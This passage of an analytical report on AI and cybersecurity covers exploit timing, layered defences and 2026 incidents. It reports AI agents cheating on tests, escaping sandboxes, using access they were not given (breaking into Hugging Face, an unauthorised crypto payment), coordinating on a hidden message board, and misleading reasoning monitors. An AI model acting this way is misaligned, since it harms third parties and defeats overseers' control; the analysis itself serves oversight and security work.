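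The average also covers only flaws that attackers used. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that time. The great majority of published flaws have no known attack, so they have no time-to-exploit figure to include.

VulnCheck measures the time from a flaw's publication in the CVE catalogue to the first known attack. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may be getting faster, but the sample also included a smaller share of old flaws. About 26% of newly exploited flaws in 2025 had been public for more than two years, compared with 19% in the first half of 2026. That change would lower the median even if attackers exploited new flaws no sooner than before.

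The starting date is also imperfect, because VulnCheck uses CVE publication as a stand-in for when defenders learn of a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that, according to Garrity, the reality is more complex because some flaws appear in other public notices. If a software maker announces a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the CVE record appears on Friday, VulnCheck counts the attack as coming before publication, even though careful owners had two days' warning.

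Verizon's 43-day median for patching is shorter than the 80 days, but concluding that defenders are comfortably ahead would also be wrong. Attackers exploited half of the flaws in less than 80 days, many of them on the first day, and most organisations never completely fixed most of the flaws in CISA's catalogue.

### Has the patching window closed?

ITPro's *This will be a major revamp of almost everything we do* (2026) reports a much stronger claim made in October 2026 at ISACA Europe, a conference for security and audit professionals. Companies used to have weeks or months to install a patch before criminals could build a working exploit. Olivier Schraner, a chief security adviser at Microsoft, said this window had closed entirely and told delegates to "forget about waiting for a patch."

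VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 allow a direct test. Assuming that a patch was available when each flaw was published, they show how many flaws owners could have patched in time:

| First known attack | Flaws | Share | What patching could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day, or with no publication | 116 | 23.4% | Too late for the first victims, but protects later ones |
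| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15.2% | Protects owners who patch quickly |
| 32 days to a year after | 156 | 31.5% | Protects most owners who patch at an ordinary pace |
| More than a year after | 148 | 29.9% | Protects anyone who patched within the year |

More than three quarters of the exploited flaws had a window of at least a day, and 61% had one of more than a month. The claim, taken literally, was therefore false for this period.

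Patching is useful even in the first row. In 2025, according to Help Net Security, at least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before there was a patch, and three more attacked it afterwards. An owner who installed the patch immediately was safe from the later three, unless one of the first two had already broken in.

Schraner's own evidence is weak. He cited independent tracking that showed a growing share of exploited flaws being attacked before publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) shows that this share rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025, but by the first half of 2026 VulnCheck's figure had fallen to 23.4%. He also said that published flaws had risen by 51% in about two months, but that measures how many flaws people find and announce, often with a patch. In VulnCheck's data, published flaws rose by 45% from one half-year to the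 next, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%.

The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that defenders have less time to patch before attacks begin. In six months, VulnCheck recorded 75 flaws that were first attacked between 1 and 31 days after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025. An organisation that needs 43 days to finish patching would be too late for all of them. Faster patching would help most in these cases. AI may also help attackers most in these cases, because they can use a model to turn a published patch into an exploit.

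The figures also stop at the end of June, whereas Schraner was speaking in October about freely available models. The first open-weight model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks came out in July. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, already reported a faster increase for the second quarter than VulnCheck did for the half-year, with serious disclosures doubling in a year to 8,539 and newly exploited vulnerabilities rising "by up to 40%". But the announcement's headline gives a jump "from 8% to 40%", which is a different claim, and Rapid7 sells protection against this problem. VulnCheck's next half-yearly count will be a better test, particularly the number of flaws in the 1-to-31-day row.

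### Defences that work when a patch is late

Schraner wants companies to have protection besides patching, and people who think security fundamentals haven't changed largely agree. They recommend layered defences, so that an attacker who gets past one control still has to get past others. For example, an attacker who uses an unpatched flaw to take over a hospital's web server may still be unable to reach patient records on a separate part of the network.

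Anthropic recommends familiar controls, including secure default settings, multifactor authentication and thorough logs, because they don't depend "on any single patch landing in time". Verizon also calls for "Refinement, not revolution". It found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed used techniques with at most one previously known example, so defences against known techniques should still stop most of it. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. However, Verizon and Mandiant were both describing attacks from before Mythos Preview.

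Layered controls provide much less protection when the same failure can defeat all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past each of three controls. If the controls fail independently, the chance of getting past all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if one stolen administrator's password opens all three, it equals the chance of stealing that password. Mandiant's investigators see this problem in practice, and *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) advises companies to take their backups and management systems off the login system that everyone else uses. Otherwise, an attacker who controls that login system can encrypt the company's data and destroy the backups too.

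Security products also have flaws, and VulnCheck found that attackers exploited them faster than flaws in most other kinds of software. Spies prefer to target routers and remote-access devices at the edge of a network, which usually can't run the software that detects intruders. In Mandiant's cases involving one backdoor used on these devices, the attackers stayed for 393 days on average. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so they could find an intruder but be unable to tell how they got in.

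Defenses that rely on people noticing an attack also have less time to work. Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the groups now arrange it in advance. No analyst can read an alert and respond in 22 seconds, so either the response must be automatic or the network must be designed to contain intruders.

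The biggest limit is that many organisations don't have these layers yet, and building them takes longer than installing a patch. A company that is slow to patch may therefore be even slower to build them. The Shostack + Friends Blog recommends dividing networks into small parts and giving each program only the access it needs, but concedes that these design changes take more time. Even simpler fixes can be slow. In Verizon's data on outside suppliers, only 23% had fully fixed missing or badly secured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts, and resolving half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months.

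## Judging whether speed caused the 2026 security failures at AI companies

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that run software and take actions on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents show only that something failed, though people often cite them as proof that AI has outgrown its controls. The same controls might have failed with an older model, or might have worked if somebody had followed ordinary practice.

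Four questions help to tell these explanations apart:

1. Was the missing control already known and available? If it was, the company could have prevented the incident without inventing anything.
2. Would a less capable model have caused the same harm? If so, the growth in capability was not the cause.
3. How long did detection and repair take? If a failure goes unnoticed for months and then takes days to fix, probably nobody was looking. If the company notices at once but needs months to fix it, the control is slow to build.
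4. Did the same kind of failure recur after repair? If a competent repair soon fails, that type of control may be too weak. Careless repairs fail too, so one has to know what the company did.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and the agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. They ran in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet connection, and without some of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models.

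OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August, gives a timeline. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet through a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages, and an OpenAI team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service over two days and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

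OpenAI contained the agents on 20 July, a day after another alert and four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. That was 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access and 23 days after the June alert. The early July repair took two days to make and worked for about two days.

Several of the missing controls were well known. Many of the agents' workloads shared one login credential, although limiting each program's access is a basic rule of security. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents but had done little of it for research workloads. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. On 19 July, agents also took over a machine through a publicly known flaw in its operating system.

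However, the agents also found flaws in the shared service that its maker did not know about, so OpenAI had no patch to install. It could still have arranged its network so that a single compromised service didn't give access to the internet. OpenAI admits that it based its controls on its understanding of the threat at the time and did not expect agents in separate tests to cooperate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. California, which later sued OpenAI, puts the number of agents in the attack itself at about 700, according to the Czech-language article *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (Centrum.cz).

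It is hard to tell whether a less capable model would have done the same harm. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size, also took part. One of its agents repeated an attack on a Hugging Face server, but the server's access controls blocked it from going further. This suggests that training for persistence mattered more than size, but neither model was weak. OpenAI could learn more by running older models in a sealed copy of the same environment.

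The test also contributed. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some may be very hard rather than impossible, but removing impossible tasks is ordinary quality control.

Independent evidence covers only part of the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period begins when testing resumed and ends a week before containment, so it leaves out the early warnings, the failed repair and the final detection. The main evidence for those is OpenAI's own account, which is more believable because it is fairly unflattering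 to the company.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three breaches by the next day. Its testing partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing.

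The missing controls were all ordinary. Anthropic names three that could have helped: checking every internet connection before a test, monitoring the test as it ran, and reading the logs more thoroughly afterwards. The models used basic methods that didn't depend on undiscovered flaws.

The earliest of the three breaches dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it. Most of the delay came from not looking, since the search that found all three took one day. That search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth breach, from January, which Anthropic found in August. At the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

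The four breaches involved four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the harm did not require Anthropic's best model. Harmful behavior also didn't rise steadily with capability. When Anthropic later simulated one of the scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

A much weaker model might never have got into a real company's systems, because each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which it might not have been able to sustain. An open connection would probably have been much less dangerous in February 2025, when Anthropic began cyber evaluations with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Progress in AI can therefore make an old kind of mistake more dangerous, even when people have long known how to fix it.

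In July, Anthropic thought the breaches were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its later investigation also supports the view that some controls are too weak for current models. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because they accepted the model's repeated description of the real internet as a simulation. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's estimate that similar monitoring would have caught its own agents. Anthropic's monitors that block actions during a run did catch the behaviour reliably.

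### Incidents disclosed since then

In October OpenAI added four incidents from June to its public list. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. In one of the four, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. OpenAI discovered this in September. It has since blocked models from using the live internet during training and testing.

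An incident on 20 September is more informative, because it came after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes it based on the state's complaint, which no court has tested. An agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person intervened.

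The answers to the four questions so far are:

| Incident | Was the control known and available? | Would a less capable model have done it? | Detection and repair | Recurrence after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Partly. Separate credentials and wider monitoring were, but some flaws had no patch | Unclear. A less persistent model of similar size did less | 55 days from first internet access to containment | Yes, about two days after the first repair |
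| Four breaches in misconfigured tests (Anthropic) | Yes: connection checks, live monitoring and log review | A somewhat weaker one did, a much weaker one perhaps not | About three months for the earliest of the first three, seven for the January breach | None of this kind disclosed |
| Hospital data and cryptocurrency payment (OpenAI) | Yes: restricted internet access | Perhaps, for the payment, since the wallet was publicly exposed | Two to three months to detect the payment | The 20 September escape also reached the internet |
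| Training-run escape of 20 September (OpenAI) | Known, but OpenAI was still building automatic shutdown in August | Unclear | Minutes to detect, two more hours to stop | It was itself a recurrence |

### What the repair times show

Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations by 31 August, at most 39 days after it halted them. During the pause, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen, moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and asked outside testers to follow new rules. The premise that important controls take years to build is therefore false for much of what went wrong.

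Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company chooses how long to pause, so the two-week length does not show how long the repair took. The incident of 20 September suggests that the repair was unfinished.

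If California's account is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting escapes but was still too slow at stopping them. Under its August plan, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically when staff didn't respond. Twenty-five days after it published the plan, a run continued for two hours after the escape was detected. Lead time was the problem in this case, because the company knew what it needed and had not finished building it. But OpenAI also chose to run the agent before the shutdown system was ready.

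### What each explanation implies for spending

One explanation is that the companies neglected ordinary security practice. The open connections, the shared credential and the months without detection are all consistent with this. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. There are also reports of older neglect. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (in Romanian) relays a Reuters investigation in which five people said that staff had taken security concerns to executives and the board. Those concerns were mainly about who could read internal documents and how well OpenAI checked its software tools, so they are better evidence of its general habits than of problems with its sandboxes. OpenAI says it regularly checks the security of its internal tools.

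If neglect is the main cause, companies should pay staff to routinely check that each sandbox is sealed, remove impossible tasks, read the logs and supervise contractors, and should give them the authority to stop a test. This costs much less than a shielded data centre, and most of it can begin within weeks.

The other explanation is that the controls suited weaker systems. This is supported by evidence that OpenAI's agents got around a serious repair within about two days, that hundreds of them cooperated, and that a model's reasoning misled a monitor. OpenAI favours this explanation to some extent. It called the breach a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and in its technical report it warns organisations not to assume that the attention of human attackers limits an attack.

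Companies that accept this explanation need to redesign their controls. They would pay for several independent barriers, automatic shutdown, and constant tests in which their own strongest models try to break out. The cost would recur, because a barrier that holds one model has to be tested again with the next.

Neglect better explains Anthropic's breaches, since a simple connection check would have prevented all four. At OpenAI, neglect explains why the trouble lasted 55 days, while the agents' abilities help explain why the July repair failed so quickly. Ordinary security practice should come first because it is inexpensive and would have shortened every incident in the table, but the failed July repair suggests that it is not enough by itself.

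A company can also work faster than its security controls can handle, however capable its models are. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The remedy is to add reviewers or produce fewer environments.

In the same month, Anthropic decided that its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses" and began a company-wide security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and the breaches happened there, which suggests that more money and urgency don't help much if a company overlooks where they are needed.

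### Why the disclosed cases cannot give a rate

The public can't calculate an incident rate because it has neither a complete count of incidents nor a count of the occasions on which one could have happened. OpenAI's list contained 19 incidents in mid-October. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 by 16 November but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks. Outsiders found at least one case first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers discovered roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode.

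The rate of harmful runs calculated from Anthropic's published totals depends heavily on the denominator. Its first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth breach, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Seven harmful runs among those is about one in 69 million. A more useful rate would count only cyber tests with an open internet connection, and there were probably far fewer of those than either total.

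The incident dates are also misleading because they might suggest that things improved after June. Most incidents on OpenAI's October list happened in May or June, but OpenAI often took two or three months to find an incident, so many from August and September could still have been missing. Companies also searched much harder after July, which alone can cause a jump in disclosures, and a company that discloses nothing may not have looked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases so far, has the same limitation because METR adds cases as it finds them.

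Better figures may be coming. METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other evaluators access to its internal systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. If it could count every escape attempt in that run and every task that gave agents a chance to escape, it could calculate the rate of attempts for one model. Repeating the count on the next model, with the same monitoring and similar tasks, would begin to show whether these failures become more common as capability grows.

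## Choosing between faster security, restricted access and slower development

If a security control will be late, defenders can try to finish it sooner. Developers can keep the dangerous capability away from attackers for longer, or slow the research that produces it. All three options fit differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 proposal to delay harmful technologies and speed up those that protect against them.

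The hypothetical 24-month control in the timing test was 5.2 months late when time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. It would be on time if its builders finished 22% sooner, or if AI progress slowed by 22%, which would lengthen the doubling time to six months. Restricting access to new models would gain roughly four to seven months, AISI's estimate of the diffusion lag, so it may not be enough. Combining modest versions of these measures is easier. For example, finishing the control two months early and withholding the capability for four months would close the gap.

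But a faster schedule involves only one project, while a slowdown has to last the whole two years and include every developer whose models the attacker could use.

| Response | Time gained | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster security | Whatever it takes off the longest chain of steps | Governments, AI companies and software owners | Builders speed up a step that wasn't holding up the project, or hurry and leave flaws |
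| Restricted access | About the diffusion lag | Developers, who lose sales, and defenders who don't get access | Somebody else releases or steals a similar model, or defenders don't use the time |
| Slower development | From a few days to a year or two, depending on the measure and who takes part | Developers, and people who would benefit from better AI | Rivals carry on, or nobody uses the time for security |

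### A national security sprint

Nevo's essay for IFP sets out the most detailed plan for building security faster. The White House would lead a two-to-three-year "sprint" to secure AI systems, with five parts:

- Software: The National Security Agency (NSA) would help AI companies audit their code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools for replacing insecure components, and for proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires.
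- Hardware: The government would release some of the anti-tampering technology it has kept to itself, pay for research on secure chips and trace where components come from. It might also stockpile critical parts, as it does with oil.
- Personnel: Agencies would design background checks for AI staff, which may require changes to employment law. Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent.
- Facilities: After a feasibility study, the government would build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners.
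- Joint operations: Every quarter, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Intelligence agencies would also tell companies what they know about foreign threats.

The pilot sites could gain the most time. A company might discover only after training a model that the model needs the strongest protection, and Nevo suggests that a pilot site could host it as an emergency measure. The government would then have a secure place to run a few models long before it finished the large data centres.

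Nevo's two reasons for expecting companies to underinvest in security call for different remedies. The first is that much of the harm falls on people outside the company. For example, if a hostile state plants a backdoor in an AI system to use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Public funding or legal liability could correct for that. The second is that companies fear falling behind rivals. This calls for a rule that binds all competitors, because researchers would lose time to a vetting programme even if a subsidy paid for it.

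The full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and much of that would go to chip makers, builders and security firms, which gives them an interest in telling the government to hurry. But Nevo's plan starts with a feasibility study and small pilots, so the government could stop before it spent most of the money. He also argues that each measure is worth taking even without the others. The buyer can ask a vendor how many months its product would cut from the project's longest chain of steps. A vendor who can't answer hasn't shown that the product would speed up the project.

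### How much of the work AI can shorten

AI can do much more programming now than when Nevo wrote in 2025. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun, reported a port of Bun (a rewrite for another language or platform) that covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. DARPA's part of the sprint includes similar work, since it would replace insecure components without changing what the software does.

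A person reading 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 134 working days to check that much code once. A study by He and colleagues from the same month found that 802 developers reached 2.09 times their baseline output, while review became the limit. Doubling the maintainers' speed would help with the backlog of flaws from Project Glasswing, but they would need to work six to seven times as fast just to stop it growing.

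Automated checks can replace some of the reading. Tests can show that a port still does what the original did, although they rarely cover everything an attacker might try. The mathematical proofs that Nevo wants are better in this respect, because a computer can check them. Somebody still has to decide which properties to prove, because even a correct proof won't protect the program if it proves the wrong property.

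AI would shorten a large construction project much less. If it halved the time for research, design, testing and adoption in the hypothetical secure data centre, those steps would take six months instead of twelve, and the whole project 30 months instead of 36. The other 24 months are spent waiting for chips, which a factory still has to make even if AI helps engineers design them. AI also can't pour concrete, and it can do little to speed up building permits or interviews with an applicant's former colleagues.

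For ordinary software, system owners carry out most of the steps that remain slow. A hospital, for example, may have to test a patch on its own equipment and find a time when it can turn the equipment off.

Rushed controls may also be brittle. OpenAI's July repair, for example, took two days and worked for about two days, and Mosca gave a similar warning about hurried changes to encryption. The safest way to shorten a project is to cut time when nobody is working, such as the months before someone approves a budget or orders the chips. Testing is a poor place to save time because it takes only three of the hypothetical project's 36 months, and without it the builders may not find out that the controls don't work until an attacker does.

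### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can give defenders a new capability before attackers get it. Supporters call this approach differential access and describe three degrees of it. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, perhaps with extra help for organisations that are slow to adopt them. They would offer riskier ones, such as writing test exploits, only to people whose identity they had checked and whose use they could monitor. They would give the most dangerous capabilities only to a few chosen defenders. The choice would depend on what the model can do, how safely a defender could handle it, and how many other people that defender protects.

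One proposal is a rapid response force, meant to reduce the need for patches after software is released. The developer of a strong model would share it with a small group of companies that many others depend on, such as Apple, whose devices billions of people use, and the security firm CrowdStrike. These companies would use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before releasing it, so users would never have to patch those flaws. They would also use it to look for intruders in their own systems. Governments might need to protect the companies from antitrust claims, since some of them compete with each other.

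Glasswing resembles this scheme, except that much of its work was on software already in use, so the fixes still have to reach users. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would also limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Companies don't always choose these restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone general access to GPT-5.6 and offer it in limited tiers because officials judged its capabilities similar.

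Restricting access gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, and defenders need most of that time for ordinary patching. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day, the maintainers take the customary 90 days to patch it, and system owners take another 43 days to install the patch, the median in Verizon's data on known exploited flaws. The whole process takes about 4.4 months. If attackers get a similar model after seven months, the typical owner will have finished about two and a half months earlier, but if they get one after four months, the owner will be nearly two weeks late. Funding maintainers to patch faster could therefore help as much as restricting access for longer.

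A company that holds a model back can lose some of its lead over rivals. *Tech Trenches' Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that withholding Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months. Companies in a close race won't often hold models back unless they expect their rivals, or the government, to do the same.

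Access restrictions also don't stop some attackers. A capable state can build its own model or steal one. Limits on what customers may ask for don't protect the weights, and a thief who has the weights can ignore those limits. A company worried mainly about theft needs a secure data centre even if it restricts access.

The restrictions can hurt defenders too. Small hospitals and utilities often need help most but are the least able to handle a dangerous tool securely, so a developer will tend to leave them out. They then face attackers with a capability they lack. Independent security researchers, who find many flaws in open-source software, may also lose access. A few AI companies would in effect decide who gets the best defences, and secrecy would make it hard for anyone else to question their choices.

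Developers could reduce this problem by publishing their selection criteria and letting excluded applicants appeal. They could also run the model on an organisation's behalf and share only the results. For example, a developer might simulate an attack on a water company and tell it what to fix. This would protect a company that could not safely use the model itself, but the company would have to give the developer access to sensitive systems, and the developer would still choose whom to help.

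### The case for buying time

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. According to Fortune, the signatories say these do not yet exist. *The Decoder's Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not ask for a stop or a pause. On his blog, Reece (2026) quotes a passage saying that society may need "the option to buy time", partly to develop security measures. The signatories want to prepare for slowing development, much as Nevo and the SL5 Task Force want to prepare companies to raise security quickly when they need to.

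In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to work on alignment. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states.

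He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models then were too weak to show researchers how dangerous models would behave. This is a good argument about alignment research, but it doesn't apply to most of the slow security work. Engineers can design a shielded building or a better chip without a powerful model to study, and they could have started in 2023.

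If SL5 becomes available only at the end of 2029, and companies automate AI research during 2028 as OpenAI expects, delaying AI development by a year or two could be enough for SL5 to be ready first. But the people building SL5 would have to keep working at full speed during the delay. If the slowdown also made investors lose interest in secure data centres, SL5 might still lag behind automated AI research by as much as before.

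### What companies have done

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. *Axios' AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown (2026)* describes the same problem across the industry, where many leaders think a slowdown may be necessary but none can go first without risking falling behind.

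Under the new condition, a company will pause only when it is well ahead, but competitors are usually close. Amodei himself says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company has therefore promised very little about what it will do when competitors are close.

Companies have nevertheless held some work back. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. But by December AISI was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision evidently didn't stop development of the series.

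Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the protection of its weights and the quality of its alignment. It says that no incident prompted the delay. The company judged that a security control was late and postponed the new capability to allow time to improve it. The decision became widely known on 30 November through Amodei's second essay on the subject and reports such as Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) includes the passage announcing the delay.

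Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei (2026) wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a more general power to control the pace of development.

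In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates how much time these measures would gain. By his estimate, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, these delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay.

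These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But they show how little delaying one activity may slow the whole field. Anthropic's other research continues while it waits to begin pretraining, and so does everyone else's research.

The six weeks may still be useful for security. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic's security staff have six more weeks to prepare to protect its next model from theft. Lifland measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, and by that measure defenders worried about attackers' models in general gain only days.

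### Whether anyone can rely on a voluntary slowdown

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company also continued to release products in the autumn. The announcement came eleven days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% that day, although index-fund purchases may explain some of the rise. The blog concedes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, even if nobody can check its exact length.

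The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts alignment and security work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Embedded evaluators could help by examining what researchers use a new model for. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but says AI companies have not given them everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect intellectual property.

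Lifland mainly objects that the plan is far too small. He believes making very powerful AI safe will take many years of slower progress, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects large benefits from the technology, and thinks developers can make it safe.

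Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a slowdown of "a year or two" by American companies alone would use up that lead. He therefore needs China either to slow down as well or to fall further behind. *The Indian Express' Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chip exports to China and stronger protection against the theft of models. Agreement looks unlikely for now. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that President Trump answered the first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the response from China called it a "Cold War playbook".

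A slowdown by the leading company therefore depends on good security, because a rival that can copy the leader's weights can use the delay to catch up without doing the research. People who want a slowdown also have a strong reason to support the sprint, and protecting the weights may be the part they need soonest.

### When a firm should use better AI less

Firms that use AI can also slow down, by giving it less of their work. Choi's model shows when this would be sensible. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (*d*), and its profit is:

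profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is how capable the AI is, μ is how well the firm is organised to benefit from it, and λ is how costly a breach would be, which depends partly on how well the firm can contain one. The first two terms are the gains from AI minus the cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage. The damage grows with θ because Choi assumes that better AI gets wider access.

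If λθ is greater than 1, so that some security spending is worthwhile, the best level of deployment is:

α\* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

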